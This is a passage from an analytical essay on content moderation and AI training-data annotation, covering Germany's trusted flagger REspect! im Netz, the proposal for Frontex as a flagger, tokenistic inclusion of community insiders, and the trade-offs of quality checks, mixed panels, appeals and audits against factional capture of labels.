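In Germany, critics fear capture by the government. Bundesnetzagentur (2024), the German regulator, announced REspect! im Netz, a reporting centre run by a youth foundation, as the country's first trusted flagger. Euronews (2025) reported criticism of the centre's funding, 95% of which was said to come from the state. Critics also point to the regulator's guide for applicants, which listed negative effects on civil discourse among the things flaggers might look for. A category that vague could cover harsh but legal criticism of the government that funds the flagger.

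The regulator answered that public bodies can qualify and that grants don't prevent certification. REspect! im Netz's *Ergebnisse der Tätigkeit als Trusted Flagger im Jahr 2025* (2026) says that 90% of the centre's funding is public and that none comes from platforms. The centre's lawyers assess every report, the federal police check those the lawyers consider criminal, and the platform makes the final decision. *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, argues that many accusations of censorship against the DSA misrepresent the law or generalise from individual problems in enforcing it.

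REspect's figures for 2025 allow a partial check.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Reports from the public | 21,813 |
| Sent to the federal police as possibly criminal | 4,677 |
| Sent to platforms, after police confirmed the suspicion | 1,576 |
| Removed, or blocked in Germany | 1,268 |

About 60% of the notices to platforms concerned banned symbols, and 27% concerned incitement to hatred. Only 87 notices were about insulting or defaming politicians, the offence closest to what the critics fear. Platforms removed about half of those posts, compared with 82% of the posts with banned symbols. Platforms evidently don't obey every notice, and they were most sceptical of the kind with the greatest risk of political misuse.

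However, REspect breaks its notices down by offence and platform, not by the politics of the people who wrote or reported the posts. If most people who use its reporting form come from one political camp, its notices will lean the same way even if the lawyers judge every case correctly.

### Insiders for show

A company can also recruit insiders, mention them in its publicity and ignore what they tell it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that red-teaming often leaves out affected communities or includes them as tokens. They cite work by Delgado and colleagues, who found that participatory projects tend to consult people without giving them power over decisions. These criticisms are of the field in general, and nobody appears to have shown that a particular developer hired insiders to label coded language and then discarded their work. Outsiders would struggle to prove it, because they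 would need both the individual labels and the final decisions.

A company can reduce insiders to tokens without meaning to. Suppose each panel has one insider and two outsiders and decides labels by majority vote. The insider flags every coded insult, and each outsider independently has a 30% chance of recognising it. At least one outsider will agree with her 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), so the outsiders will outvote her on nearly half the coded insults. The company could still truthfully say that an insider sat on every panel. To show that insiders matter, it would have to publish how many labels would have been different without them.

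### Labels in the hands of the police

There seems to be no documented case of police obtaining the labels that insiders produced for an AI project. But some organisations send similar judgments to the police as part of their work. REspect sent the German federal police about three times as many posts as it sent to platforms. It does this openly, so people who report a post there can know what may happen to it. An insider who thinks she is helping to train a filter may get no warning that her labels could reach the police.

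One argument for giving police insiders' labels is that police would make fewer mistakes. Patton and colleagues mention errors in both directions. Police misread gestures, which led to the New York gang raid, and they missed the online threats of Dylann Roof, a white man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston. An insider's explanation might have helped in New York. A bare label of "aggression" would probably have made things worse, since it would have seemed to confirm the police's reading without giving reasons. But an explanation could also incriminate the insider's friends.

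*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), which presents a German hate speech dataset, concedes that most research on content moderation can be used for surveillance and censorship. It defends the work by arguing that abandoning it would leave the targets of hate unprotected.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public posts and apply to become a trusted flagger. This would bring flagging much closer to law enforcement. Jahangir reports that none of the existing flaggers is a law enforcement body. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a post's removal or to demand information about the person who wrote it.

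The Commission says it needs these powers against smuggling networks that organise border crossings on social media. It says the proposal keeps notices separate from orders because platforms would still decide how to respond to a notice. The digital rights group EFF and 27 other organisations want the proposal withdrawn (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). They expect platforms to treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders", since refusing one could lead to an actual order.

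They also point to the Commission's draft guidelines, which recommend that authorities that can order removals should not be trusted flaggers. Frontex would only request such orders, so the wording may not strictly apply to it, but the reason for the recommendation still applies because a platform could be unsure whether it had received a report or a threat. The proposed monitoring also covers disinformation, much of which is legal.

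### What the defences cost

Recruiting through several channels reveals a gatekeeper's influence. If annotators from one organisation flag 20% of posts and those from another flag 8%, the project knows to investigate the difference. It needs several people from each channel, however, because individuals also differ, as the two Chicago insiders did. Each new channel also requires more identity checks, and an open call is the easiest channel for impostors to enter through.

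Many projects hide already-labeled check items among the posts and drop annotators who get too many of them wrong. With coded language, this can remove the best annotators. Suppose outsiders label 20 check items and misread the code in three. If the pass mark is 90%, an insider who labels all 20 correctly fails with 85%, while an outsider who shares the misreadings scores 100%. In Chicago, an answer key based on the students' labels would have marked the insiders wrong on many tweets with hand gestures.

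Random check items also miss selective cheating. If an annotator lies only about the 5% of posts that concern her friends, 40 random items will contain about two of those, and she will still score 95%. The project has to concentrate its checks on the contested subject and have other insiders write the answers, which leaves fewer of an already scarce group to judge posts. Suppose two of the five insiders in the first example are picked at random to write the answer key, and the remaining three judge every post. There is a 30% chance that both faction members are among the three and control every label, and a 10% chance that they wrote the key.

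Mixed panels work better against some factions than others. Suppose one organisation recommended three of the five insiders and another recommended two, and each panel has one insider from each organisation and a trained outsider. If a faction's two members both came from the first organisation, they can never sit on the same panel. The outsider and the honest insider can then outvote the faction's member, which protects innocent posts if the faction flags too much.

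A faction that wants to protect its own coded insults has an easier time. An outsider who misses the code will also call the insult harmless, so a single faction member is enough to outvote the honest insider. A faction member would sit on two-thirds of the panels, whereas the faction controlled only 30% before. Outsiders therefore need to read the insiders' explanations before they vote, which takes longer and sometimes forces them to choose between conflicting explanations.

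Publishing the definition lets people challenge it before annotators use it to produce thousands of labels. The Irish regulator's questions were such a challenge, but about 11 months passed between its first objection and the council's approval. Publication also helps people evade the rule. A project can limit that by publishing its criteria with well-known examples and keeping its list of recent terms private.

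Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they have drawbacks. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes 11 certified bodies that hear Europeans' disputes with platforms. The platform pays the fee whichever side wins, and users pay nothing. The paper argues that the fees now reward the number of cases decided instead of the quality of the decisions. An appeal body that doesn't know the code may also restore a coded insult because it looks innocent. The people a post targets need a right of appeal as well as its writer, because the writer has no reason to contest a decision to leave it up. The project also needs to correct the label in its training data, or the next model will repeat the mistake.

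Limits on how labels and explanations are used protect both annotators and the people they write about. A contract can forbid the client to use labels for investigations, and a project can delete explanations once the codebook is finished. Patton and colleagues publish only parts of their statistical data so that nobody can trace the users. This stops other researchers from rechecking the labels, which is one of the few ways to discover that a faction has captured them. A project could instead give two or three outside auditors full access under the same limits, and let someone other than the client or the recruiting organisation choose the auditors.
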